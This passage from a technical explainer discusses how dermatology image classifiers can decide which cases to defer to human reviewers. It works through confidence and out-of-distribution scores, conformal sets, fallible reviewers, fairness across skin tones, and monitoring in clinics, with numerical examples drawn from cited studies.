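A fixed threshold on the highest class probability can get these decisions backwards. Suppose a classifier lists only eczema and psoriasis, and the true chances for one photograph are 30% eczema, 10% psoriasis and 60% scabies. Even a perfect classifier must split all the probability between the two listed conditions, so it gives eczema 75%. For a second photograph, the true chances are 60% eczema and 40% psoriasis, so it gives eczema 60%. Any threshold that defers the first photograph also defers the second, and a threshold of 70% defers only the second. Under the Google costs,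 it is better to defer the first and answer the second.

Narasimhan and colleagues prove more generally that any fixed threshold on the highest class probability leads to a suboptimal decision in some situations. They add that the maximum logit can fail for the same reason, since neither score contains information about what novel cases look like.

The main practical difficulty is that no one can calculate p(x | novel) for diseases that have not yet appeared. Narasimhan and colleagues propose two ways to approximate the rule. One combines an existing confidence score with an existing OOD score and needs only known images. The other also learns from a "wild" collection that mixes known and novel images. The second could suit a skin clinic, because its ordinary patients already provide such a mixture. They report competitive results on benchmark image datasets, but clinic photographs would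 be a harder test if the novel conditions closely resembled known ones.

### Combining two scores

Xia and Bouganis offer a simpler recipe, called SIRC, which starts with a confidence score and raises the doubt when the image's features are unusual. With the highest class probability as the confidence score and their default settings, it is

doubt = (1 − max p) × (1 + exp(−(t + 3))).

Here t is the number of standard deviations by which a second, feature-based score lies above its average for known images. Images from outside the training distribution tend to have a low t. One such score measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions in which known images vary, with the sign reversed so that unusual images score low.

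For an image with typical features, t is 0 and the second factor is 1.05, so the doubt is almost the same as from confidence alone. At t = −5, the factor is 8.4. An eczema image with typical features and a highest class probability of 0.6 therefore has a doubt of 0.42, while an image of a novel condition with a highest class probability of 0.9 and t = −5 has a doubt of 0.84. Confidence alone would rank the eczema as more doubtful. However, if the highest class probability for the novel condition is 0.99, its doubt drops to 0.08, and the system would probably answer rather than defer.

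Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC on classifiers trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-50, each measuring how well a score separates correctly classified known images from a group that the system should reject. ViM is an existing OOD score that adds a feature-based measure to energy. The SIRC row shows the version that starts from entropy.

| Score | Misclassified known images | Outside images, average of nine sets | New classes similar to known ones |
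|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 90.4% | 91.0% | 85.6% |
| Entropy | 90.1% | 91.8% | 85.9% |
| Energy | 82.1% | 92.1% | 82.0% |
| ViM | 80.6% | 92.3% | 78.9% |
| SIRC | about 90% | 93.4% | 85.9% |

Energy and ViM do slightly better than the highest class probability on outside images on average, but much worse on misclassified known images. A clinic that chose its score by the outside-image average would let through more wrong answers on hard known cases. SIRC avoids this loss, but it does no better than plain entropy on new classes that resemble known ones, which are the closest of these sets to unlisted skin diseases. SIRC's average gain comes from easier images, such as textures and random noise.

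These results suggest starting with an ordinary confidence score and adding a second score only if it helps on the clinic's own cases. Xia and Bouganis also note that a developer can set the threshold without novel images, for instance so that the system answers 95% of the known validation cases it classifies correctly. This limits needless deferrals but doesn't measure how many novel cases the system would answer instead of deferring. Archived cases of rare conditions can give a rough estimate of that number.

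### What the flags contain

The same flags can be useful for deciding which cases to defer but misleading as a sign that a condition is new. In a hypothetical clinic with 1,000 patients, 600 are easy known cases, 200 are hard known cases and 200 are novel cases. If the score flags 5%, 50% and 60% of these groups, respectively, it flags 30 easy, 100 hard and 120 novel cases. Of these 250 flagged cases, 48% are novel.

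In a second clinic, only 5% of patients have a novel condition, and the ratio of easy to hard cases is the same as in the first. Of 1,000 patients, the score flags about 36 easy, 119 hard and 30 novel cases. Only about 16% of the flagged cases are novel, although the detector has not changed.

Suppose also that the classifier is right on 95% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, whether or not the score flags them. In the first clinic, the classifier would have been wrong on all 120 flagged novel cases, on 50 of the flagged hard cases, and on one or two of the flagged easy cases. About 69% of the flags would therefore stop a wrong answer, compared with about 49% in the second clinic. A flag in the second clinic is a reasonable warning that the classifier may be wrong but poor evidence of an unlisted disease.

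If the first clinic's reviewers can see only 100 patients, they should start with those for whom deferral saves the most. Under the Google costs, the expected saving is

1 − (1 − q)(a + 0.5).

Deferring a case that is certainly known, and that the classifier has a 40% chance of naming correctly, saves 0.1. Deferring a case with a 60% chance of being novel saves 0.44, even if the classifier would be 90% accurate on a known condition. With these costs, a detector that separates hard known cases from new conditions is most valuable when reviewers are scarce. But the order of priority between the two cases would change if the hard one might be a melanoma and the clinic assigned a higher cost to a missed melanoma.

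### When the reviewer may also be wrong

The Google costs set the cost of deferring a novel case to zero, which assumes that the clinician gets it right. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) drop this assumption in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*. They define the expected cost of deferral as the cost of the review plus the reviewer's error rate multiplied by the cost of the resulting mistake. They also calculate the break-even review cost, above which deferral is no longer worthwhile. Their experiments use two-class tabular data, such as fraud records, but the calculation also works for images.

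In the first clinic above, perfect reviewers would prevent about 172 wrong answers in 250 reviews, or 0.69 per review. Each review is therefore worth doing if its burden is less than 0.69 times the harm of a wrong answer. Now suppose the reviewers are right on 98% of the easy cases, 60% of the hard ones and 70% of the novel ones. They would make about 77 mistakes, so the net number of wrong answers prevented would fall to 95, and the break-even burden would fall to 0.38 times the harm of a wrong answer.

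Reviewers may well be this fallible on hard cases. In the study by Cino and colleagues, the dermatologists' majority diagnosis was wrong for most of the images that all five networks misclassified. It was still right more often than the networks on these images, but a clinic can't know in advance which cases its classifier will get wrong. The cases it defers will therefore include some that the classifier would have diagnosed correctly and the reviewer may not.

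In the prospective melanoma study described earlier, the algorithm was much more accurate than the dermatologists on the lesions the dermatologists felt least sure about, so replacing its answer with a dermatologist's would have lowered accuracy on those lesions. A clinic could instead show the reviewer the classifier's answer, ask for a second opinion or order a biopsy. The relevant comparison is between the classifier and whatever the clinic would do after deferral, measured on the deferred cases rather than on all patients.

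### Separate routes for hard and new cases

A short list of diagnoses, such as "eczema or psoriasis", may help the reviewer with a hard known case but could mislead them when the condition is new, because every name on the list is then wrong. This is a reason to route the two kinds of case differently if the system can tell them apart.

One option is conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible conditions instead of a single one. In the version that Singh and colleagues recommend, the developer sets each condition's threshold so that the model gives that condition at least the threshold probability in 90% of its validation cases. The set for a new image contains every condition whose probability reaches its threshold. If future known cases resemble the validation cases, the set will include the correct diagnosis for at least 90% of cases of each condition.

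Suppose the thresholds are 0.35 for eczema, 0.30 for psoriasis and 0.50 for acne. An image with probabilities of 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04 gets the set "eczema, psoriasis", which suggests a hard known case. An image with 0.34, 0.28 and 0.38 gets an empty set, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign of an atypical or out-of-distribution case. They defer both kinds of case to the same reviewer, but a clinic could send them to different reviewers.

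The sets are only as reliable as the probabilities used to build them. If the model gives a photograph of scabies a 90% probability of eczema, the set contains only eczema and the system answers instead of deferring. Up to 10% of known cases fall below the threshold for their own condition, so some empty sets will come from hard known cases.

Before building two routes, a developer should measure how well a score separates hard from novel cases among those already flagged. In the first clinic, the 250 flags include 100 hard and 120 novel cases, so 55% are novel if the easy cases are left out. Suppose that a second score has an AUROC of 0.60 between the two groups, with normally distributed scores of equal variance, and that the clinic sets it to send 80% of the novel cases to a specialist route. That route also receives about 68 hard cases, so 58% of its cases are novel, barely more than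 the original 55%. The other 24 novel cases go to a reviewer who expects a listed condition. With an AUROC of 0.85, 78% of the cases on the specialist route would be novel, which might justify building it.

With the weaker score, the clinic would do better to keep one queue and tell reviewers that the condition may not be on the list. A reviewer can then decide whether the patient needs another photograph or a biopsy.

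### Learned deferral or a threshold

In learned deferral, the developer adds a "defer" output to the network and trains it with a loss that penalizes deferring less than a wrong answer but more than a right one. The alternative is to train an ordinary classifier, estimate its uncertainty and defer when that uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned deferral methods with five uncertainty methods on the task of detecting glaucoma in photographs of the retina. They used 101,442 images, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. If a method defers the right images, its balanced accuracy on the rest should rise as it defers more.

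For the learned methods, balanced accuracy rose at first, then fell at deferral rates of around 15% for one and 40% for the other. The second had learned to defer mainly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Both were hard to adjust, because each new deferral rate required a new training run and small changes to the penalty had large effects. Three of the uncertainty methods worked as intended: plain softmax, a Bayesian network and SWAG, which samples several versions of the network's weights from around the end of training.

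Adding blur or noise to the test images made the learned methods even harder to control. On noisy images, only SWAG and the Bayesian network kept working as expected, and SWAG gave the best results overall. The Bayesian network's uncertainty values, however, were so small and tightly bunched that setting a threshold would be impractical. With some methods, a slight change in the uncertainty threshold made the system defer every image.

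The worst uncertainty method was Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Leibig and colleagues had used it with good results for diabetic retinopathy, but here its accuracy fell as it deferred more cases. A method that works on one task may therefore not work on another, even when the photographs are similar. Differences in implementation may partly explain the result, since Wundram and Baumgartner applied dropout only near the end of the network.

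Their results favour a threshold over learned deferral for a clinic that expects its images to change, but the evidence comes from one collection and artificially damaged versions of its images. On real photographs from a new camera, none of the models classified glaucoma acceptably, so there was no point in testing deferral. The researchers did not test new diseases either. A network that learns deferral only from known conditions has no examples of new ones, as was true of the melanoma models that Young and colleagues trained to abstain.

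### Skin-triage studies from 2026

Two recent skin studies include a deferral rule, but neither shows how well the rule handles novel conditions. In *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, Khan and Ahmad (2026) trained and tested a system on different parts of the labelled ISIC 2019 images, so all eight conditions were known. The table shows the effect of deferring the most uncertain cases. Its figures cover only the cases that the system still answered.

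| | No deferral | 10% deferred | 20% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.7% | 93.2% | 95.1% |
| Melanomas missed | 13.8% | 9.2% | 6.5% |
| Basal cell carcinomas missed | 7.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Squamous cell carcinomas missed | 14.3% | 10.6% | 7.9% |

The first accuracy figure is a balanced accuracy. If it behaves roughly like plain accuracy, the system gets 103 of 1,000 cases wrong. After it defers 100 cases, about 61 wrong answers remain among the other 900, so about 42 of the deferred cases were errors. Only about 22 of the next 100 deferred cases were errors. Under the Google costs, the first 100 deferrals as a group would raise the total cost, because they cost 50 and prevent errors costing 42. A clinic that assigns a higher cost to missed cancers could still choose to defer these cases.

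In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) trained a system to recognise four conditions (melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, nevus and benign keratosis) and fixed its deferral rule using only its development collections. When they tested it on smartphone photographs from another collection, its macro-F1, an average over conditions that penalises both missed cases and false positives, fell from 74.3% to 54.9%. Selective coverage, the share of cases the rule lets the system answer, also worsened, as did the accuracy of its confidence scores.

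The study tested novel conditions separately, using images from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a collection with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. For diagnoses outside the four, it found "limited OOD separation". The deferral rule used only the classifier's confidence, entropy and conformal sets, not the OOD score. The study gives good evidence that a rule set on one kind of image may not suit another, but it doesn't show how many patients with unlisted conditions the rule would defer.

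### Unequal deferral across skin tones and diagnoses

A single threshold can defer some groups of patients much more often than others, even if the AUROC is the same for all groups. Suppose the scores for known cases average 0 on lighter skin and 0.5 on darker skin, and novel cases score 1.35 higher on average in each group. If the scores for each type of case in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC is 83% in both groups. But a threshold of 1 flags 16% of known cases on lighter skin and 31% on darker skin. It also misses 36% of novel cases on lighter skin and 20% on darker skin.

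Guha Roy and colleagues report only AUROCs by skin type, which can't show a difference like this. Their test set also has only 28 known cases of skin types 5 and 6, too few to measure such a difference for the darkest skin. If the system flagged 30% of them, the margin of error would be about ±17 percentage points. Khan and Ahmad did not test their system by skin tone, and they note that lighter skin dominates ISIC 2019.

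A higher deferral rate for one group can be fair. If the classifier is less accurate on darker skin, the rule derived above should defer more of those patients, and forcing equal deferral rates could give them more wrong answers. But if the classifier is just as accurate on darker skin, and the score is higher only because the training set contained few such images, those patients wait longer for no benefit. To tell these situations apart, a clinic needs the false alarm rate, the miss rate and the error rate among answered cases for each group.

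The same problem arises between diagnoses. Singh and colleagues point out that a conformal method with one threshold for all classes can meet a 90% target overall while including the correct label for 96% of common cases and under 1% of rare ones. In their experiments, using a separate threshold for each class raised the rare-class figure by an average of 61.7 percentage points. For skin conditions, separate thresholds would make the system less likely to leave out a rare cancer, but they would also tend to put more conditions in each set, so the clinic would defer more cases. A condition with only a handful of validation cases can't have a reliable threshold, so the clinic may prefer to defer whenever such a condition is a serious possibility.

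Khan and Ahmad found that deferral reduced the share of missed cases for all three cancers, but the rates still differed. After deferring 20% of cases, the system missed 7.9% of the squamous cell carcinomas among the rest, more than twice the rate for basal cell carcinomas. A clinic could set a stricter threshold for lesions that might be squamous cell carcinoma, though this would mean more reviews.

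### What to monitor in use

Similar rises in the number of flags can have different causes. In the first clinic above, flags would rise from 250 to 295 if 100 easy cases became hard, for instance because a new assistant took blurred photographs. They would rise by about the same amount if 100 more patients had novel conditions and 100 fewer had known ones. To find the cause, reviewers should record for every flagged case whether the condition was on the list, whether the classifier's answer was right and whether the photograph was good enough.

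Reviewers should also check a random sample of the cases the score did not flag. In the first clinic, 80 of the 750 unflagged patients have a novel condition, so a sample of 100 would contain about 11 of them. If a sample of 100 contains none, the true share could still be as high as 3%, so a clinic worried about a rare but dangerous disease would need a larger sample.

The clinic should track these results separately by diagnosis, skin tone, site and camera, pooling several months of data where groups are small. It should also record how long deferred patients wait and how often reviewers' diagnoses agree with later biopsies, because delays and reviewer errors both reduce the benefit of deferral. If the share of novel cases changes, the developer has to recalculate q and perhaps move the threshold.

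When a clinic starts using a new camera, it should test the classifier before anyone adjusts the threshold. If the classifier no longer recognises listed conditions, as happened with the retinal photographs, the clinic should stop using its answers on those images until the developer fixes it. Changes to the list of conditions also require new thresholds. Once reviewers have collected enough cases of an unlisted disease, the developer can add it to the list. Patients with that disease then count as known cases rather than novel ones, though they will probably be hard cases at first.
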